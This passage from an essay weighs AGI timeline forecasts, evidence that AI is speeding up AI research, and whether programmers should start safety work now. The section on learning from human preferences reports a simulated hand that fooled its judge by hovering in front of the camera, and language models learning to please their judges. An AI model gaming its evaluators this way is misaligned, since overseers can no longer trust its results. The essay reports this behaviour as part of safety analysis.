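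The forecast may also be for an event that is not very dangerous. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has a question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test by convincing judges that it is human, resolve ambiguous sentences, answer school mathematics questions and learn an old video game. A developer could train one network on exactly those four tasks, though people who use the forecast date as a deadline argue that a system able to do all four could probably do much else, including AI research.

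The campaigners are right that preparation should be complete well before the median forecast date. But the choice of 10% is arbitrary, and the right figure depends on what the preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also define a stronger system that is better than top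 human experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he had shortened that to two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives his definition of AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities. It also describes his proposed test, in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1912 has to discover general relativity on its own. Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, Inc. Russia reported.

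The table lists these alongside older forecasts. The Metaculus dates are from its question list in late July 2026, and Karpathy's is from the interview in which he said AGI was a decade away.

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI researcher that a company prefers to the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
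| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes the four "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | About 2035 |
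| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats most professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 40% chance by 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2017 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2062 |

The forecasts from Hassabis and the first Metaculus question are for almost the same year, but they do not support each other much, because a system could pass the four tests and still be far from able to discover general relativity. The forecasts in the lower rows have later dates partly because they use stricter definitions and partly because they were made earlier. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra came out and before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

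Forecasters also change their minds quickly. Lifland's median forecast for the stronger of the two AI Futures systems was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by January 2026. Ten months later, he and all his co-authors each gave at least a 35% chance of it arriving before 2028. Anyone who changed career plans with each new forecast would have changed them twice in that time.

### Whether AI research is beginning to feed on itself

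The AI Futures dates are so early mainly because the group expects AI to speed up AI research, so that each improvement helps researchers reach the next one sooner. But the easiest discoveries usually come first, so each improvement also tends to take more work than the last.

Some invented numbers show why the balance matters. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, while the next requires 1.2 times as much work. The next improvement then takes 0.8 times as long, and so does every one after it relative to the one before. Even an endless series would take only

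12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Real progress would hit a physical limit first, but it would be extremely fast by then. If each improvement instead requires 1.8 times as much work as the last, each takes 1.2 times as long, and progress slows even with AI's help.

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it will pass 90% in early 2027. The index can't show which projection is right, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

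METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because outsiders collected it. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

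In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to explain why a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra, whose 2020 forecast used comparisons with the brain, now works at METR but did not see the confidential version of the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because algorithms get better. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. When algorithms normally provide a share *a* of progress, the factor is 1 + 1/*a*, which is 3 if they provide half and 2.5 if they provide two thirds. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
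2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

The second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, the square would become a cube and the range would be 8 to 27. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But METR considered those polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier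 Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

The doubling is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate of the speedup from test scores is 1.9 times, but that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger.

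Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable excuse, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it was not confident about that either.

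The AI Futures forecast depends largely on this one assessment. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. That forecast was too cautious, but a model that was just so far off is not a very good guide to the following year. Others were surprised too. Zvi mentions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

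Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion, based on OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work, where progress looks much slower. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so METR and Naam are looking at different companies. They are also measuring different things, since METR heard that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting people, with little work done by AI alone. A model that cannot finish a long project can still save a researcher many hours, so METR and Naam could both be right about 2026.

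They cannot both be a good guide to 2027. A superhuman AI researcher has to carry out long projects without people, and Naam's figures are the best public evidence about how far models are from that. But the figures cover only a few months, and the models they cover may be weaker than the unreleased ones METR studied. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is not yet clear whether the effect will compound. More data may not end the argument, because people disagree about what such measurements mean as well as about the measurements themselves. For that reason, METR (2025) ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results.

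### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasters have a poor record on tests of AI, mostly because they expected too little. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In spring 2026 the institute asked what length of task models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

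In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern over 18 months, including in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks readers would have done well to interpret their "in six months" as six to eighteen months.

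These misses are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made that mistake mispredicted many test results at once. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. The expert panel's definition of AGI depends on ordinary professional work, so its date of 2050 may be less mistaken than its forecasts about mathematics suggest.

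Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A large minority of the panel expects much faster or much slower progress than the median forecast.

### Judging the person who makes the forecast

Expertise in one subject is often mistaken for expertise in another. A chip designer can say how quickly memory is getting faster, and a neuroscientist can say what happens in a dendrite, but neither has special knowledge of how much computing power general intelligence needs. Forecasting is a separate skill, which people improve by making many predictions and checking them. The safety researcher Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, gives the example of Andrew Ng, a well-known deep-learning researcher who said in 2015 that fearing killer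 AI was like fearing that Mars would become too crowded. Turner argues in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) that fame doesn't prove a person understands this subject.

Ng's remark is also hard to prove wrong because it has no date. A useful forecast describes something that people could observe by a certain time. Dettmers's prediction that larger training runs would stop helping by the end of 2027 does this, even if it turns out to be wrong.

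Money can bias people in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied it, and investors like to hear that a company is improving quickly. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to call the dangers remote. Campaigners and safety organisations depend on donors who are worried. Hassabis has admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates may be partly advocacy. A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight. Several safety researchers have left well-paid jobs while giving warnings, which shows that they are sincere but not that their dates are right.

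The AI Futures forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 does fairly well by these standards. Its makers forecast AI progress for a living and publish their methods. By their own count, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which Todd considers one of the more accurate forecasts. They want a pause in AI development, so an alarming result would support their case, but they also published the new dates when their forecasts moved later. The forecast is hard to test because nobody can observe whether a company would rather dismiss its researchers if it has not done so, and a slowdown would void the prediction.

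Karpathy's estimate that AGI is a decade away is a good sceptical claim for comparison. He has trained large networks, so he has a better idea than most people of what they lack, but he based the date on experience rather than a forecasting model. He made the estimate before he joined Anthropic, and people who build AI usually gain more from promising quick results. His record on agents is mixed, since he reversed his low opinion of them within three months. AGI could arrive early and prove him wrong at any time, but nobody can confirm his estimate before the mid-2030s. Until then, the best check is whether models acquire the abilities he said were missing, especially memory that lasts from one task to the next.

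### Combining forecasts that disagree

A programmer does not have to pick one forecaster. She can give each a weight and average the probabilities, provided that the definitions are close enough. The stronger AI Futures system and the expert panel's AGI both have to do nearly all professional work. AI Futures gives about 50% for its system before 2028, taking the middle of the range. The panel's figures imply about 3% by then, if the probability builds up evenly. With a weight *w* on AI Futures, the combined chance is

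P = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 3%

Giving AI Futures a weight of one in ten produces a combined probability of about 8%, while one in four gives 15% and one half gives 27%. Doubling the panel's 3% would add less than three percentage points to any of these results, so the short-term answer depends almost entirely on how far she trusts AI Futures. The panel matters much more for 2050, because its forecast alone would give her a 40% chance of AGI by then.

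## Whether to act now or wait

A programmer who puts the chance of general intelligence before 2028 at 15% still has to decide whether to act this year. Premise 3 is that such systems may arrive too soon for people who start later to finish protecting against them. Whether this is true depends on how long the work takes and how much warning people get. Premise 5 is that the expected benefit of acting far outweighs what a programmer gives up, which depends on how much she gives up and how much difference she makes. People who prefer to wait have good arguments against both premises.

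### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015, a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. In the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared the risk to overpopulation on Mars. He granted that this might one day be a pressing problem, with people dying of pollution, but he wouldn't work on it because "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work usefully on anything so far away. He repeated the comparison at a conference in 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again in 2017 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Both times he was more worried about lost jobs.

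So Ng thinks that working on the danger now does no good, though he does not deny that it could become real. People who take the danger seriously accept this reasoning if AI is far enough away. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, for example, says that nobody should be working on AI safety in a world where AI is 500 years away and nanotechnology is 20 years away.

The comparison works for Mars because people would see overpopulation coming long in advance. If a thousand settlers landed and their number doubled every 25 years, they would take 500 years to reach a billion. Ng's reasons for expecting similar warning of dangerous AI have not held up well. In 2015 he pointed out that translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than any person could in a lifetime, yet translated much worse, and concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.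 In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer on Quora, he hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data and said nobody could predict when one would come. That meant nobody could know that the danger was centuries away. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting unlabelled text, were such a breakthrough and came within a few years.

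By February 2026, Ng was predicting that it would take decades to build AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. That is different from predicting when AI might turn evil, but it is the forecast that matters for premise 3.

### What people gain by waiting

Option value is what people gain by putting off a decision until they know more. Suppose general intelligence will come from one of two kinds of system, and a programmer can give one year to safety work. The year is worth 100 if she works on the right kind and nothing otherwise. If she works now, she has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, so the year is worth 50 on average. If she waits until everyone knows which kind it will be, she is sure to choose correctly but has a 10% chance of being too late, so the year is worth 90 on average. In general,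 if *p* is the chance that present work fits the eventual system and *q* is the chance that waiting makes her too late, she should wait when 1 − *q* is greater than *p*.

This is a strong argument, and these numbers support it by a wide margin. But it assumes that she will learn in time which kind of system matters, even if no one does early work to find out.

Later work may also be easier because tools improve. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought it roughly true that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. People can now also hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research. But the same systems speed up AI development. Suppose general intelligence is ten years away and developing protection takes six, so people can wait four years. If AI doubles the speed of both, general intelligence is five years away and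 protection takes three, so they can wait only two. If AI still doubles the speed of development but makes safety work only 1.2 times as fast, protection takes five years and they can't wait at all. To let them wait longer than the original four years, safety work would have to become more than six times as fast. That seems unlikely, because safety research needs judgment about which questions matter, and models are still bad at that.

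False alarms do harm too. Ng wrote on Quora that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". In a later letter, *Don't Believe The Hype!*, he describes an 18-year-old who feared AI would leave him no meaningful work by the time he graduated. Ng worries that other young people will decide not to learn to code. Yann LeCun made a related complaint in 2013, reprinted by Slate Star Codex, that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades" because disappointed funders cut research budgets.

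These harms come from telling the public that general intelligence is about to arrive. A programmer who quietly restricts what her company's agents can do doesn't frighten anyone or discourage students. Fear of false alarms is therefore a weak reason not to prepare, though it is a good reason to be careful about announcing dates.

### Smoke in the waiting room

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky replied to people who wanted to postpone safety work until general intelligence was visibly close. He argued that no event before its arrival will serve as a fire alarm that makes everyone agree it is close.

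He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, and smoke soon began to fill the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

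If each student in a group of three had acted independently, with the same 75% chance as a student sitting alone, at least one would have reacted in

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

of the groups. The actual figure was three groups in eight, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, sees that they look calm as well, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

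Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. Yudkowsky says people leave when the alarm rings because they know nobody will think them foolish. He suspects that fear of looking foolish also holds people back over AI, more than doubt about when general intelligence will arrive. Suppose someone thinks a 50% chance of general intelligence within a certain number of years is too uncertain to act on. Yudkowsky suggests she imagine that everybody else accepted that figure and thought it right to act. If acting would then feel easy, the uncertainty was not what stopped her.

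Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see general intelligence coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. He accepted that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, but argued that not knowing how to build something feels much the same two years beforehand as fifty years beforehand.

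Suppose somebody rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, and general intelligence arrives when it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 years, and it is still 20 years just before the final roll, so even a reasonable forecast can fail to warn people. If protection takes five years, the chance that general intelligence arrives before people finish is 1 − (19/20)⁵, or about 23%, whenever they start. AI progress is less random than this, because test scores and time horizons have grown fairly steadily, but forecasters still change their dates often.

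### Whether experts behave like the students

The students in Latané and Darley's experiment had minutes to decide, and could judge only by the smoke and each other's faces. AI researchers have years, and they publish their reasons and argue in public. A calm colleague is also better evidence than a calm actor, because she may have thought about the danger and found good reasons not to worry. Latané and Darley staged an emergency in which staying calm was the wrong response, so their experiment cannot show that calm experts are wrong about AI.

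There is some direct evidence that experts did hide their concern. In another passage that Slate Star Codex reprinted in 2015, Stuart Russell wrote that senior people in the field who had never publicly expressed concern were privately thinking that they needed to take the issue very seriously. Prominent researchers now warn of the danger in public, so even a programmer whose colleagues look calm can see that other experts are worried. Pluralistic ignorance therefore explains inaction less well than it did when Yudkowsky wrote.

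His prediction that people would dispute every sign has held up better. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but he added in an interview quoted on the same blog that "many people won't accept that this has happened". People already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI. If people can't agree whether general intelligence is here, they are unlikely to agree beforehand that it is five years away.

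But Yudkowsky underestimated how visible the signs would be. In his imagined scenario of the final years before general intelligence, critics could still say that no AI held a sensible conversation. Programs have held sensible conversations for some time. People also obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, which suggests that the lack of an obvious alarm need not stop people from responding in time. A company or government could decide in advance what it will do if models reach a certain ability, and practise doing it.

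### How early a sign has to come

Waiting is safe only if a clear sign comes earlier than the lead time of the protective work. People also need time to recognise the sign and get started, so the full condition is

S > L + R

where S is the number of years between the sign and the arrival of general intelligence, L is the lead time, and R is the time people take to react. If protection takes five years and people need two to agree on what they have seen and hire staff, the sign has to come more than seven years ahead. If it comes four years ahead, they finish three years late.

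Few people who recommend waiting say which sign they are waiting for. Yudkowsky borrows Russell's comparison to aliens due to land in thirty years. He thinks anyone who seriously proposed doing nothing yet would have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start, and that people without one are just putting it off.

He once tested this at a conference where most of the famous researchers on a panel agreed that general intelligence was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and scoring 80% or 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences. This is only his account of one panel, but people who struggle to say what AI will be unable to do in two years are poorly placed to rule things out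 for ten years.

People can also take longer to react than they expect. Before the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI took weeks to understand signs in its own records.

### A calculation with a missing number

A programmer who thinks waiting is risky still has to decide whether her own contribution is worth the cost. She might try to calculate its expected benefit. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

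10% × 1/1,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 lives = 0.8 lives

The 10% is the chance that general intelligence arrives too soon for people who wait but not for people who start now. One in a billion is how much her work would lower the chance that it then kills everyone, and eight billion is roughly the number of people alive. The result, 0.8 lives, is an average, because she has one chance in ten billion of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. If her effect is a hundred times smaller, the average falls to 0.008 lives.

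The table shows how the answer changes with both uncertain numbers.

| How much one person lowers the risk | 3% chance of arriving too soon | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 2.4 lives | 8 lives | 40 lives |
| 1 in a billion | 0.24 lives | 0.8 lives | 4 lives |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0024 lives | 0.008 lives | 0.04 lives |

The answer is about 17 times larger with the highest chance of early arrival than with the lowest, and 1,000 times larger with the largest personal effect than with the smallest. Nobody can measure that personal effect. Detecting it directly would require comparing billions of worlds in which a programmer did the work with billions in which she didn't. The effect might even be negative, if her work helped a company build a dangerous system sooner. Because nobody could prove either choice wrong, a programmer who wants to change jobs can pick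 the top row and one who wants to stay can pick the bottom row.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations of this kind altogether in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. They say AI risk has no useful set of past cases and no precise model, so the probabilities are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is fair criticism of the number in the left-hand column, but it seems too harsh on forecasts of when AI will acquire particular abilities, since people can at least compare those with measured trends.

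### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Another objection is that calculations like this let a tiny probability of a vast harm determine the decision. Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for this problem. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people. You don't believe him, but however low a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims high enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better choice. The programmer's calculation can go wrong in the same way. If 0.008 lives is too few to justify leaving her job, she can count future generations too, and a thousand times as many lives would raise the figure to 8.

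The usual reply is that the danger from AI isn't that improbable. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop technology that humanity might not survive, they should urgently investigate it and take precautions. This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't settle what one programmer should do, because her own chance of making the difference may still be one in ten billion.

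Voters are in a similar position. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but votes add up. If a million programmers each lowered the risk by one in a billion, together they would lower it by one in a thousand, which is large enough to take seriously. But officials count every vote, while safety research on the wrong problem may add nothing however many people do it. The comparison helps only if programmers have some reason besides the size of the stakes to believe that a particular kind of work is useful.

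One reader who replied to Chappell thinks there is no such reason. The reader argues that the risk isn't neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously, and that nobody can research the safety of a technology that does not exist. The second claim is close to Ng's, and people can check it against safety work from before the era of language models.

### Two early attempts

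Much early safety theory was about an idealised agent with an explicit goal, usually a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. Researchers asked how to express human values as such a function and how to keep a machine's goal from changing when the machine rewrote its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested one approach in an answer that Slate Star Codex quotes. His "Gödel machine" would change its code only if it could prove that the change was good according to its original utility function, so its makers would have a chance to choose that function well at the start.

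The weights of a language model do not contain a utility function that a person can read, and developers adjust those weights without proving anything about the result. Theory that relied on such proofs has had little direct use in training these models. Some more general ideas have done better, such as computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to develop the same basic drives, an early form of the instrumental convergence thesis. The July 2026 break-in gave his idea limited support.

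The other case is a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, published in 2017. They wanted to train a network to do things that are hard to define with a score, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the better one each time. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score *r*:

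P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%, and it rises as clip 1's score increases relative to clip 2's. The robot was then trained to earn high scores from the second network. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour to make.

These researchers worked with simulated robots and Atari games, which could easily have been the wrong kind of system to study. But their method needs only a person who can say which of two results is better, so it also works for text. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to train language models to follow instructions, including the model behind ChatGPT. Ng's argument fails in this case because the research was useful for systems that nobody had yet built.

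The method has not solved the problem. In one early trial, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the person judging it. Language models trained on human judgments can likewise learn to say what pleases the judge. The method also made chatbots far more useful as products, which probably drew more money into AI development. Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell how much safer a piece of safety work made people.

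This case also gives a rough lead time of five years. If other protective work takes as long, people who start in late 2026 will finish in late 2031, and those who start five years later will finish in late 2036. The expert panel's cautious forecast implies about an 8% chance that general intelligence arrives between those two finish dates, if the probability builds up evenly. So premise 3 does not depend on the most alarming forecasts.

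### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord explains why the two cases turned out so differently. The further away a danger is, he says, the harder it is to see what would help. Early researchers may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of a danger, or do work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

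Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. A group heading in the wrong direction should find out as soon as possible. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent persuading others to help might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought it plausible that early work of this sort was worth ten times as much. Some research also has to happen in sequence, but he was unsure how many years this adds.

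His advice assumed that most of the danger was 25 to 35 years away. Money that earns 3% a year doubles in about 23 years but grows by only 16% in five, and a student who needs four years of training can't help with a system that arrives in three. Shorter timelines therefore make direct work more attractive. Direct work is also more attractive because researchers can now study AI agents that companies are already using, so researchers are less nearsighted than they were in 2014.

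Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a further reason for direct work. Many people will have a chance to prepare for general intelligence that arrives late, but only people working now can prepare for an early arrival. He assumed that each extra year of work adds less as the total grows, and compared the value of work aimed at the two cases:

value(early) / value(late) = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

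Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need the answer. "Early" meant within twenty years, and "late" meant the fifty years after that. A handful of researchers at his Oxford institute guessed how the two cases compared. Their middle guesses were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that people would have done a tenth as much work by then. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so by these guesses work aimed at an early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at a late one.

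The guesses varied so widely that multiplying all the lowest gives 0.12 and multiplying all the highest gives 153. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, preparing for a late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for an early one. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both cases deserve attention and that people may be neglecting the early one. He suspected that embarrassment was partly to blame, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance will very probably seem to have wasted that time.

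The nearsightedness Ord describes is one side of a wider problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Programmers face the same dilemma in their own work. Adding a log of a program's activity might take a day at the start and months once a hundred other programs rely on that program, but at the start nobody knows what the log should record. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later.

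### Preparing without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for governments. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, but want policies that still help if they are wrong. They call for resilience, the ability to cope with harm when it comes, and list "no regret" measures that include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and defences against risks already identified.

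Other measures help in one future and do damage in another, so compromise may not work. If companies release their models openly, more people can use them for defence and power is less concentrated, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Allowing only a few companies to have powerful models makes oversight easier, but it also means that many products share the same weaknesses, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread among machines that all ran Windows.

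Resilience helps less against a disaster that nobody survives or can reverse. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual early effects would not make AI like earlier technologies, though its author thinks the policies may be right for other reasons. Governments also do not adopt no-regret measures automatically. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

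Early warning systems matter even to people who want to wait, because waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough. *Radical Optionality* starts from deep uncertainty about what advanced AI will be like and concludes that governments should build the ability to respond to many possible futures. A government that wants the option of inspecting AI companies in 2030 has to train inspectors before then. The value of keeping options open can therefore be a reason to start some work now rather than do nothing.

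### Different steps need different probabilities

The more a programmer must give up to take a step, the more likely an early arrival of general intelligence has to be for the step to be worthwhile. If a step means giving up *c* and would bring a benefit *b* if it turns out to be needed, it is worth taking when the chance of needing it is above *c*/*b*. With invented numbers, giving up 1 for a possible benefit of 100 is worthwhile if that chance is above 1%. Leaving a career might mean giving up 40 for the same possible benefit, which raises the threshold to 40%. If the programmer can try the new work for six months and return to her old job, she might lose only 10 if she is wrong, and the threshold falls to 10%.

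The least reliable estimate is *b*, because it includes the personal effect, which nobody can measure. If the true benefit is ten times smaller, the small step is worth taking only if the chance that general intelligence arrives too soon is at least 10%, which is still within the range of serious forecasts. The six-month trial would be worthwhile only if that were certain, and leaving the career would be a mistake even then. Anyone considering a large step therefore needs good evidence that the particular work will help, as well as a forecast. Some small steps make sense without a forecast or much faith in one's own importance. For example, limiting what a company's agents can access also protects the company against accidents this year, and may be worth doing for that reason alone.

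## What programmers owe and what they can do

The professional codes for programmers already require something close to limiting what an agent can access, and they apply whatever a programmer thinks about when general intelligence will arrive. But a duty to act means little unless acting helps, and premise 4 is that programmers can do something now that lowers the expected harm.

### What the codes require

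The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), one of the main professional societies in computing, has a code of ethics that obliges computing professionals to report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm. If managers do nothing, professionals may have to "blow the whistle". The code also warns that misguided reports can do harm, so professionals should look into the facts first.

The code has stricter rules for machine learning. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, programmers should take "extraordinary" care to find and reduce its risks. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, programmers have to keep reassessing it during use or not deploy it. Language models fit that description, so testing them only before release doesn't meet the standard.

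The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, an older code published in 1999 by a joint task force with the ACM, goes into more detail about reporting. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. They should disclose "any actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe it poses to users, the public or the environment. They should raise serious breaches of the code with the people involved, or go to the authorities if talking to those people is impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. They have to keep their employer's secrets only where secrecy is consistent with the law and the public interest. Managers should not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

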